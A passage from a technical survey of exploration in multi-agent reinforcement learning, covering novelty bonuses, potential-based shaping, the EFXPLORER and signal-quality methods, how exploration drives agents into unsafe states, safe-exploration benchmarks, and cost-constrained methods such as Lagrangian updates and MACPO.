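Böhmer and colleagues tested this on a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide, where four agents start in the middle and hunt two prey. Catching the prey in the valley gives a reward of 5, catching the one on the mountain gives 10, and either catch ends the episode. Half of the agents' attempts to move up fail, so they can easily settle for the valley prey.

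Across eight seeds, the bonus made independent Q-learning learn faster but kept it from reaching the best policy. With ICQL, the decentralised agents learned faster still and stayed with the best policy once they had found it. The central agent's episodes remained suboptimal, but this no longer mattered because that agent wasn't going to be used.

The experiment doesn't include a central agent without a bonus, so it can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of seeing the full state. Böhmer and colleagues think the extra speed most likely comes from seeing the full state. The approach also requires an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Q-learning can do this, but standard policy-gradient methods need corrections to do so.

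### Potential-based shaping

Another remedy restricts the form of the bonus. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that $\gamma$ is the task's own discount factor and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Adding up the bonus over an episode of $T$ steps shows why:

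$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

All the terms in between cancel, leaving one that depends only on the starting state. The policy can't affect that state, so the bonus changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. In a team or a game, this is true for each agent whatever the others do, so the equilibria don't change either.

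For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an unexplored room has a potential of 1, while everywhere else has 0. An agent gets 0.9 for entering the room. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The visit therefore earns nothing, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus would let the agent keep the reward for entering.

Ordinary novelty bonuses don't meet the condition, because they are never subtracted later. If a designer uses novelty as the potential, the potential falls as the room becomes familiar. When the system adds a potential of 1 as the agent enters and subtracts only 0.7 as it leaves, the agent keeps most of the difference, and the bonus can change the best policy again. To prevent this, the system would have to subtract the same value that it added.

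The guarantee covers which policy is best but does not cover whether the agents will find it. Potential-based shaping works well when the designer already knows roughly which states lead towards the goal. It is weaker for open-ended exploration, because the agent loses its incentive to take a detour once it has learned that later penalties will cancel the bonus.

### Novelty without loss of task return

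Constrained optimisation keeps the novelty bonus as it is and limits what it may cost the task. EIPO, a single-agent method from 2022, maximised task reward and bonus together under the constraint that the policy also be optimal for the task. EFXPLORER, the method of Son and colleagues, maximises novelty alone and requires only that the team do no worse at the task than it did before:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i J_{i,\text{int}}(\pi^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{ext}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{ext}}(\hat\pi)$$

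Here $\hat\pi$ is a reference policy, such as the one from the previous round of training. The name comes from the epigraph form, a standard way of rewriting a constrained problem with an extra variable. Each agent $i$ gets its own variable $z^i$, and training tries to raise the total of these variables while keeping

$$\min\bigl\{\,J_{\text{ext}}(\pi) - J_{\text{ext}}(\hat\pi),\;\; J_{i,\text{int}}(\pi^i) - z^i\,\bigr\} \ge 0$$

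$z^i$, which Son and colleagues call an exploration budget, works more like a quota for how much novelty the agent should collect in an episode. A higher value pushes the agent to explore more. The bonus is based on successor distance.

To use this during learning, the algorithm needs a number for each step. It compares two:

- The task advantage is how much better or worse the team's action is for the task than what the reference policy would usually achieve from that state. It includes later rewards, so an agent can step aside in a corridor and lose a little time if this lets everyone through sooner.
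- The novelty surplus is the novelty the agent can expect from now on, minus what remains of its budget. If an agent has 2 left to collect and finds 0.5, it has 1.5 left, apart from a small adjustment for discounting.

EFXPLORER's update uses the lower of the task advantage and the surplus. Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.3 and a surplus of 5. A weighted sum with $\beta = 0.1$ gives $-0.3 + 0.1 \times 5 = +0.2$, so training would encourage the action even though it hurts the task. The minimum is −0.3, so EFXPLORER discourages it. Raising the surplus to 500 would leave the minimum unchanged but increase the weighted sum to 49.7.

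The protection is weaker when an agent is behind on its novelty budget. Suppose it has 10 left to collect, can expect 8 after this action and would normally expect 7. The surplus is $8 - 10 = -2$, which is lower than the task advantage of −0.3, so novelty determines the update. The practical algorithm then uses the action's novelty advantage, $8 - 7 = +1$, and encourages the action even though it hurts the task. The budgets therefore have to stay low enough for the team to reach while still doing the task.

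A second, outer update sets them:

1. The team plays a batch of episodes in parallel.
2. The algorithm keeps only the episodes whose task return beats a running reference based on earlier successful episodes.
3. From these, it picks the episode in which the agents together collected the most novelty.
4. It moves each agent's budget part of the way towards what that agent collected in the chosen episode:

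$$z^i \leftarrow \alpha_z\,\hat z^i + (1-\alpha_z)\,z^i$$

If no episode has a task return above the reference, the budgets stay the same. Suppose the reference is 10 and three episodes have task returns of 12, 11 and 8, with total novelty of 6, 9 and 20. The algorithm ignores the third episode, despite its high novelty, because its return is below 10. It picks the second, which has more novelty than the first. If agent 1 collected 5 in that episode and its budget was 2, then with $\alpha_z = 0.3$ its new budget is $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 2 = 2.9$.

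Son and colleagues prove that if both numbers are non-negative for every action the agents take, the task return can't fall. Training only approximates this, using estimated advantages and states that the old policy visited. They bound the error from using the old policy's states by

$$\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon N \alpha$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest possible task advantage, $N$ is the number of agents and $\alpha$ is the most that any agent's action probabilities change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, eight agents and a change of 1%, this is about 32 times the largest advantage. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in practice, so the case for EFXPLORER depends on its experiments.

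### How EFXPLORER performed

Son and colleagues tested EFXPLORER on particle tasks, simulated physical tasks such as pushing a heavy package, and SMAX, a faster imitation of the StarCraft battles. The main comparisons used five seeds, and some additional ones used three. EFXPLORER generally did better than the standard team algorithm MAPPO and three methods that encourage exploration or diversity. In two tasks where several agents control parts of one robot body, it did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly better.

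The most detailed comparison comes from a battle of five marines against six. Returns are normalised so that 0 is random play and 1 is a fixed reference score. The second row shows how often the number of marines attacking equalled or exceeded the number of enemies within range.

| After 20 million steps | EFXPLORER | Weighted sum, β = 0.1 | Weighted sum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised return | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
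| Attacks without being outnumbered | 80% | 30% | 22% |
| Episode length, in steps | 65 | 14.5 | 13.9 |

The EFXPLORER marines stayed together, drew out a few enemies at a time, and won 60% of battles. With $\beta = 0.1$, the marines rarely discovered how to attack and retreat. With $\beta = 1$, they split up and soon died.

The best weight also depends on the task. In one task, eight agents have to cross a corridor that only two can pass through at once. A weighted sum worked well with $\beta = 0.1$ but worse with 0.02 or 1. The agents explored too little at 0.02, and the bonus outweighed the task reward at 1. A Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts to enforce the constraint, didn't remove the problem, because results depended heavily on its starting value.

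The choice of $\beta$ mattered less in other tasks. Son and colleagues averaged the weighted sum's normalised returns over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1, and got 0.99 in a chase task and 1.00 in a task where agents spin a wheel. EFXPLORER got 1.00 in both. EFXPLORER also has settings to choose. Son and colleagues used values of $\alpha_z$ from 0.1 to 0.7 for different tasks, although a poor choice mostly slowed learning instead of ruining it.

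They also removed or replaced parts of the method:

- Fixed budgets failed at both extremes. Budgets of zero suppressed exploration, and very high ones disrupted coordination.
- Freezing the budgets at their initial values slowed learning on the package task. After 6 million steps the normalised return was 0.16, compared with 0.76 for the full method. After 9 million, the gap had narrowed to 0.80 against 1.07.
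- Requiring episodes to beat the best return so far, instead of a running reference, let a few lucky episodes block further increases in the budgets.
- Novelty based on pseudo-counts, entropy or random network distillation gave worse results than successor distance. So did measuring distance over the joint state or over each agent's observations, which change with its teammates' behaviour.

Part of EFXPLORER's lead over other methods therefore comes from its bonus, separately from how it handles the constraint. EFXPLORER took about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO and used about twice the memory.

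### Giving more exploration to agents with steadier bonuses

Oh and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with EFXPLORER's, keep the weighted sum and adjust the weight. Their method from May 2026 also uses successor distance, and gives agent $i$ the reward

$$r_i = r^{\text{ext}} + \beta\,h_i\,r^{\text{int}}_i$$

The shared weight $\beta$ falls as the team's average return $R$ rises:

$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + \frac{\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\kappa(R_{\text{target}} - R)}}$$

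Lowering $\beta$ as the return rises, rather than on a fixed schedule, keeps the bonus high until the team has learned something. With the corridor task's settings, $\beta$ starts near its maximum of 0.5, falls to 0.3 when the return reaches the target of 400, and approaches its minimum of 0.1 at a return of about 800.

The individual weight $h_i$ depends on how steady the agent's bonus is. If $\mu_i$ is the average bonus and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation, the signal quality is

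$$q_i = \frac{\mu_i^2}{\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2}, \qquad h_i = 1 + \lambda\,(q_i - 0.5)$$

with $h_i$ limited to between 0.1 and 2 on most tasks. An agent whose bonus averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1 has a quality of 0.8. If the numbers are the other way round, the quality is 0.2. With $\lambda = 3$, as in the corridor, the first agent's weight is 1.9 and the second's is 0.1. Oh and colleagues reason that an agent in open space gets a consistent bonus from its own movements, while one near the bottleneck gets a bonus that depends on what its teammates happen to do.

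But a steady bonus can be uninformative. An agent that receives the same bonus whatever it does has a signal quality of 1 and gets the maximum weight, even though the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one action to another. With nearest-neighbour entropy, an agent in front of a noisy TV would be close to this case.

Oh and colleagues ran seven tasks with ten seeds each. These are the average returns on four of them:

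| | Corridor | Chase | Battle, 8 against 9 | Battle, 27 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (MAPPO) | −1,477 | 3,622 | 0.542 | 0.430 |
| Fixed β = 0.1 | −259 | 3,542 | 0.585 | 0.449 |
| Falling β only | −552 | 3,392 | 0.582 | 0.141 |
| Individual weights only | −20 | 3,823 | 0.476 | 0.448 |
| Both | 190 | 4,930 | 0.591 | 0.447 |

The full method had the highest return or was statistically tied for it on all seven tasks, but it clearly beat every alternative only in the chase. In the corridor, it scored higher than a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1, but results varied so much between seeds that the two were statistically tied. The full method's results varied less (a standard deviation of 224, against 708 for the fixed $\beta$). The individual weights made the most difference in the largest battle. Without them, raising the minimum $\beta$ to 0.3 cut the return to below 0.2, but with them the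 team could use that setting without that drop.

The falling $\beta$ probably contributed less than one would expect from the design. Returns in both battles stay below 1, so the formula keeps $\beta$ almost constant there. In the corridor, $\beta$ would still be about 0.46 at a return of 190. Oh and colleagues report that $\beta$ fell close to its minimum in that task, which doesn't fit the published settings and returns unless the schedule uses returns on a different scale.

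The method also depends on successor distance. Entropy, random network distillation and visit counts gave all agents similar signal quality in the corridor, and average returns fell below −1,000. Those runs used a smaller $\lambda$ and only five seeds, so the comparison isn't exact. Neither paper compares EFXPLORER with signal-quality weights, and both methods assume that all agents share one task reward.

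### Harm that the task reward doesn't count

EFXPLORER's constraint protects only what the task reward measures. In its corridor task, a collision between agents reduces the reward by 1.5, and an agent earns 0.5 for each step it spends at its goal. Without discounting, three extra steps at a goal offset one extra collision, so the constraint allows a policy that adds both. In the package task, the reward Son and colleagues describe depends only on how far the package moves towards its target. The agents could collide twice as often without violating the constraint, as long as the package made the same progress.

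Preserving task return therefore doesn't guarantee safety. The task reward may not count the harm, and even if it does, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset the penalty. Son and colleagues leave separate safety constraints to future work. Oh and colleagues use "exploration safety" to mean that training doesn't collapse when $\beta$ is high. Their experiments don't measure whether agents cause damage while they explore.

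## How exploration leads agents into unsafe states

A novelty bonus is largest in states where an agent has the least experience, and so the least data about what can go wrong. An agent that maximises the bonus therefore goes first to the states whose dangers it is least able to predict.

### Novelty and unreliable estimates of harm

Suppose an agent estimates the chance of harm in a room as the fraction of its $N$ visits that were harmful. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, this estimate is within about $1.36/\sqrt{N}$ of the true chance at least 95% of the time, which is 14 percentage points after 100 visits and 1.4 after 10,000. The count-based bonus, $\beta/\sqrt{N}$, is therefore proportional to this margin of error.

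*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the choice between allowing and blocking an action whose risk is uncertain. The data suggest that the action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. An optimistic system uses the lower figure and allows the action, while a cautious system uses the higher figure and blocks it. The cautious system then collects no more data on that action, so the interval stays wide.

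Random network distillation uses prediction error as a reward for exploration. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same error as a warning, to keep a language model close to familiar data.

Burda and colleagues saw their own agents drawn to danger. Once an agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, walking between laser gates and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such states stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The exploration bonus also spiked several times when the agent lost a life.

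### When and where the harm happens

Harm can occur during training or after deployment. During training, the exploration bonus directly rewards an agent for entering a dangerous state. The deployed policy no longer receives the bonus, but it may still follow a route past a hazard because it learned that route when the bonus made it worthwhile.

A simulated robot that drives off a ledge a thousand times wastes only computer time, and it may learn to avoid ledges. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most of reinforcement learning's successes came in simulators, where mistakes have no real consequences. They expected more training to move into the real world, because people and very complex systems are hard to simulate. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for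 Help*, add that an agent whose work is general enough will meet unfamiliar situations once it is in use, even if it was trained entirely in a laboratory.

### Weighing the bonus against the harm

Suppose the $N$th entry to a room earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and every entry has a 5% chance of causing a harm with a penalty of 10. The expected penalty per entry is $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. The bonus is 1 on the first entry, 0.71 on the second, 0.58 on the third and 0.5 on the fourth, when it no longer exceeds the expected penalty. A learner that correctly weighs the bonus against the penalty therefore enters three times and causes 0.15 harms on average.

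Ten agents that keep separate visit counts enter the unsafe state 30 times in total and cause an average of 1.5 harms. Sharing one count would stop the whole team after three entries and reduce the average to 0.15 harms.

Unlike most explorers, this learner knows the risk in advance. The table shows the effect of removing that knowledge or changing the size of the bonus. Staying out of the room has a value of zero, and the agent can continue after a harm.

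| Learner | Entries | Expected harms | Ten agents, separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk is 5% | 3 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Knows the risk, but the bonus is twice as large | 15 | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Believes the risk is 1% | 99 | 5 | 50 |
| Estimates the risk from its own entries | about 20 | about 1 | about 10 |

The last learner encounters no harm in its first three entries 86% of the time. When this happens, it estimates the risk at zero and keeps entering until a harm occurs. If that harm occurs within the first 100 entries, the estimate rises enough to make the learner stop.

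The agent can also stop exploring too soon. If its first entry into the room causes harm, it estimates the risk at 100% and never returns, even if the room leads to the goal. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in practice. Heavy penalties for early violations can make agents avoid regions that are risky but rewarding, which traps them in poor policies.

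Adding a constant to a learner's estimate of harm doesn't reliably help either. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) studied learners that underestimate harm and found that adding 5 to the estimate led to more frequent violations than adding 3.

### What several agents add

Suppose ten agents each act randomly 5% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one acts randomly in a given step is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The chance that two or more do is about 8.6%, or roughly 86 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

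Random actions that are safe alone can be dangerous together. A warehouse robot can swerve into an empty aisle without harm, unless another robot swerves into it from the other side at the same time. If ten agents each act randomly in 5% of steps, independently of one another, two or more do so at once in 8.6% of steps. With twenty agents, the figure roughly triples to 26%. Lowering each agent's rate from 5% to 1% reduces the figure for ten agents more than proportionally, to 0.4%.

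Some hazards arise only when agents act jointly. For example, a bridge might be able to carry one robot but not two. Agents seldom reach such combinations by chance, just as they seldom find rewards that require two agents to be in place at once. After 10,000 steps, two robots might each have spent 100 steps on the bridge but only one step there together, so the bridge would look safe from each robot's own record.

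The size of the bonus depends heavily on how the system measures novelty. With individual counts, being on the bridge earns a bonus of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. With counts of joint positions, having both robots on it earns about 1. By rewarding new joint positions, the second method is better at finding the cooperative behaviour described in earlier sections, but it also makes the robots more likely to collapse the bridge. A method like CMAE, which sends every agent towards the same rarely visited state, would also expose the whole team if that state were dangerous.

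A team can also fail when only one agent explores. Suppose two robots that meet in a corridor have both learned to keep right. Keeping left would be equally safe if both did it, but if one robot explores by keeping left, the other still keeps right and they collide. If each independently keeps left 5% of the time, they collide in $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of their meetings. The robot following its trained policy contributes to the collision as much as the one exploring, and its training data may contain few examples of how to recover.

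### An argument that thorough exploration ends in destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly when some mistakes are permanent. The agent is never reset, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it can't rule out in advance any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

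Such an agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from wherever it is. Even an agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing better is possible from inside the trap.

The argument needs one assumption, called No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

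1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions, such as stepping off a ledge, only a limited number of times, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Another possible environment is identical to the true one so far, except that the next attempt brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the other environment it misses paradise forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
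4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such sequence infinitely often.
5. If one sequence destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or ends up without any recurring opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with much freedom to act in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself. A weaker form of asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent to do well only on average over time, leads to nearly the same conclusion.

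The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it applies only to agents that never give up on a possibility. The learner that stopped after entering the dangerous room three times isn't asymptotically optimal, since it would miss a paradise that began on the fourth entry. An exploration bonus that fades can let an agent stop in the same way.

Stopping exploration can even be the best decision. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other has a 50% chance of never giving any reward, and otherwise gives 1 per step from some unknown time onwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth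 at most 0.455, so an agent that reasons correctly from its beliefs stops exploring.

### Replies to the argument

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake, which is reasonable for a simulator that can be reset. Some researchers define safety as the ability to undo every action, but Ray and colleagues object that this definition also rules out good irreversible actions.

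Cohen and colleagues give up asymptotic optimality and let a mentor explore instead. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The exploration is as safe as the mentor, but Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own beliefs.

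One experiment placed Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where every trap was, which is a generous assumption, but it otherwise moved at random and had no skill at finding rewards. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps.

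Early proofs about mentors assumed small environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed that an agent with an adviser can keep its total loss growing more slowly than time despite traps, but only for a finite set of environments with finitely many states. Plaut and colleagues extend this kind of guarantee to infinitely many states. They illustrate why an agent needs outside help with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which until it tries one.

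The agent asks the mentor for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen. Its total shortfall compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. Both results depend on local generalisation, the assumption that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, but less reliably as the states differ more. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, explains that some such assumption is probably unavoidable, because without it the agent could not safely make even one mistake.

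The assumption is harder to meet in a team. A second robot that moves one metre onto the bridge changes the joint state very little, but it turns a safe crossing into a disaster. The guarantee also weakens as the state gets more dimensions. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for $n$ dimensions, so the average shortfall per step shrinks like

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

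For one robot on a warehouse floor, $n = 2$, and a million steps reduce this factor to 0.1. For four robots, $n = 8$, and the same number of steps reduces it only to 0.46, while reaching 0.1 would take $10^{18}$ steps. These figures leave out constants and describe the worst case, so a real team might learn much faster.

### How researchers measure safe exploration

Much of the measurement follows OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Ray and colleagues put dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects in the way. The layout changes every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1, which is separate from the task reward.

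They recommend reporting the finished policy's return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

A run of 10 million steps with a cost rate of 0.025 contains 250,000 unsafe steps, even if the finished policy is perfectly safe. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can hide a bad start, because the cost rate is averaged over the whole run.

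Their results show why both cost figures are necessary. They compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with a version that adjusts a penalty on cost, using three seeds on each of the 18 tasks with hazards. After training, the penalised version exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as plain PPO did, but its cost rate over training was still 24.5% of plain PPO's. Part of this gap arises because the cost rate also counts harm within the limit. The penalised version's return was also only 24% of plain PPO's.

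Later benchmarks, such as *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), have extended this design. *Safety-Gymnasium* compares 16 algorithms on 54 tasks, including some where several agents control parts of one robot body. It formally defines each agent's cost as a function of the state and that agent's own action. If a collision happens only when two agents move at once, it can therefore affect the cost only through the resulting state, which makes it harder to tell which agent caused it.

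*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, June 2026) introduced Minigrid Safe, a set of small grid worlds with chance events and additional agents that behave randomly or adversarially. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) still describes safe multi-agent learning as a young field, in which one agent's constraints depend on what the others do.

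### Recent violation counts

Algorithms that ignore cost far exceed the cost target on these benchmarks. *OmniSafe* (2023) reports average costs between 448 and 960, against a target of 25, for four unconstrained algorithms on four tasks in which simulated robots had to respect a speed limit.

Constrained methods now do much better during training. The January 2026 work on underestimated costs reports no constraint violations throughout training on its speed-limit tasks, also with a cost limit of 25. But "no violations" means the average cost per episode stayed within the limit. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a run of 1,000 episodes with 24 unsafe steps each would still count as having no violations.

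Few studies directly compare safety violations with and without an exploration bonus. The closest is *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), in which a single agent earns a bonus for going where its model of the environment is uncertain. The agent may choose only policies that would stay within the cost limit even under the worst model that fits the data.

The cautious version broke no constraints in ten episodes of exploration on two simple control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, though it ended with a somewhat lower task return. A version with the same bonus that relied on its average model did break the constraints, as did another bonus-driven method. The experiment shows that caution can prevent a bonus-driven explorer's violations, but not how many of those violations the bonus caused.

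In three navigation tasks with camera images and sparse rewards, As and colleagues also removed the bonus. The agent with the bonus earned far more reward than the one without it and broke its constraint only once across the three tasks. But they designed this comparison to measure the bonus's effect on reward, and the agents first had 200,000 steps of practice in which safety didn't count.

Removing the exploration bonus doesn't necessarily make an agent safe. In another task from the same paper, an agent that explored with random actions started out unsafe and still learned a worse model than the agent with the bonus. A bonus could reduce harm in the long run if it leads an agent to learn the limits of safe behaviour early.

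The most recent comparison also points in that direction, but it measures something milder than harm. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents with and without an intrinsic penalty that broadened their exploration, then counted their attempts at actions the environment didn't allow, leaving out the first in each episode. The penalty reduced these attempts from 9.87 to 4.65 per episode on one set of 128 episodes, and from 10.12 to 5.09 on another.

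The multi-agent experiments in earlier sections mostly measure returns, coverage and win rates, so they don't settle the question for teams. A direct test would train the same team with $\beta$ at zero and at several positive values, and count every harm from the first step of training. It would also need hazards that, like the bridge, no agent can trigger alone.

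## Limiting harm with cost budgets

In the risky room example, the designer had to choose the penalty of 10 per harm, which determined how often the agent went in. With a cost budget, the designer instead decides how much harm is acceptable, and the learning algorithm works out the penalty.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. As in Safety Gym, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step. The agent has to solve

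$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected total cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible.

The best policy within a cost limit may have to be random. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a cost of 40, or a slow one, with a return of 4 and a cost of 10. If the limit is 25, always taking the fast route exceeds it, and always taking the slow one leaves 15 of the budget unused. Choosing each route at random half the time gives an average return of 7 at an average cost of 25. Half the episodes still cost 40, which is allowed because the limit applies only to the average.

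### Limits on each agent and on the team

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, extended this model to teams that share one reward. Each agent $i$ has its own cost $c^i$ and its own limit $d^i$:

$$J^i_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c^i(s_t, a^i_t)\Bigr] \le d^i$$

The cost is discounted, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of one at the start.

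Individual limits can fail to prevent a joint hazard, such as a bridge that can carry only one robot. Suppose each robot's cost is the number of steps it spends on the bridge, with a limit of 10, and each robot needs 8 steps to cross. Both robots meet their limits whether they cross one after the other or together, but crossing together collapses the bridge. A team cost of 1 for every step with both robots on the bridge would be zero if they cross separately and positive if they cross together. The designer could also add this to each robot's own cost, but it would still effectively be a team cost.

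A team limit has other weaknesses. If it applies to the average cost of four robots, one robot can have a cost of 100 while the others have none, and the team still meets a limit of 25. A team cost also doesn't show which agent should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three robots pushing a load towards an obstacle. One has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If all three get the same penalty for a crash, their corrections can conflict until the load stops moving.

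### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to enforce a limit is to give cost a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and subtract it from the return:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. In the example with two routes, $\lambda = 0.2$ makes both routes equally good, since $10 - 0.2 \times 40$ and $4 - 0.2 \times 10$ both equal 2. The fast route is better for smaller $\lambda$ and the slow route for larger $\lambda$.

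Nobody knows the right price in advance, so training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr)$$

If the multiplier is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, the measured cost is 30 and the limit is 25, the new multiplier is $0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.0$, so each unit of cost cancels twice as much reward as before. If the cost then falls to 22, the multiplier drops to 0.7.

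### Why costs overshoot

The multiplier rises only after the team has exceeded its cost limit. Unless the multiplier hits zero along the way, its total rise equals $\eta$ times the total excess in the measured costs. With $\eta = 0.1$, going from 0 to 1 therefore takes a total excess of 10, such as two measurements of 30 against a limit of 25. With $\eta = 0.001$, it takes 200 such measurements, each of which may be an average over many episodes.

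The policy also needs several updates to respond to a change in the multiplier. By then the multiplier may be too high, and it comes down only while the team stays under its budget. A larger step size shortens the initial violation but makes the multiplier swing more widely.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) found both problems in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 25, the cost was still 83 after 800,000 steps, though it averaged 17 by the millionth. They also tested different weights on cost in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight marines, where the limit was zero losses. A weight of 1 makes cost and reward count equally in the policy update.

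| Price of cost | Cost (units lost) | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned (0.54 at the end) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

At a penalty weight of 5, the agents avoided combat altogether. The cost also counts surviving units if any enemies remain at the end, so hiding resulted in the maximum cost. No penalty weight in the table kept the cost within the limit.

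### Updating one agent at a time

Gu and colleagues proposed two methods that became the standard baselines for teams. Both have to estimate a new policy's cost from data collected under the old policy. The estimate is reliable only if the policy changes little, so each update stays within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may diverge from the old one. In a team, an update that is safe for one agent can become unsafe when its teammates' policies change at the same time.

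The first method, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), therefore updates the agents in sequence:

1. The team plays a batch of episodes. Neural networks estimate the advantage of each action for the shared reward and for each agent's own cost.
2. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent moves to the policy with the highest estimated return that keeps its own estimated cost within the limit and stays inside the trust region.
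4. Each later agent does the same, but its estimate of the return takes into account the new policies of the agents before it.
5. If an agent's update would break its limit, the agent takes a step that only reduces cost.

The safety argument rests on a bound on agent $i$'s cost after all the agents have changed from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J^i_C(\bar\pi) \le J^i_C(\pi) + L^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu^i \sum_h D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^i_C|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

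$L^i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change, and $A^i_C$ is its cost advantage. The last term covers the error in that estimate, including the effect of the teammates' changes. It depends on the largest divergence between the old and new policy in any state. Gu and colleagues prove that if every update stays within this bound, the team's return never falls and no agent exceeds its limit.

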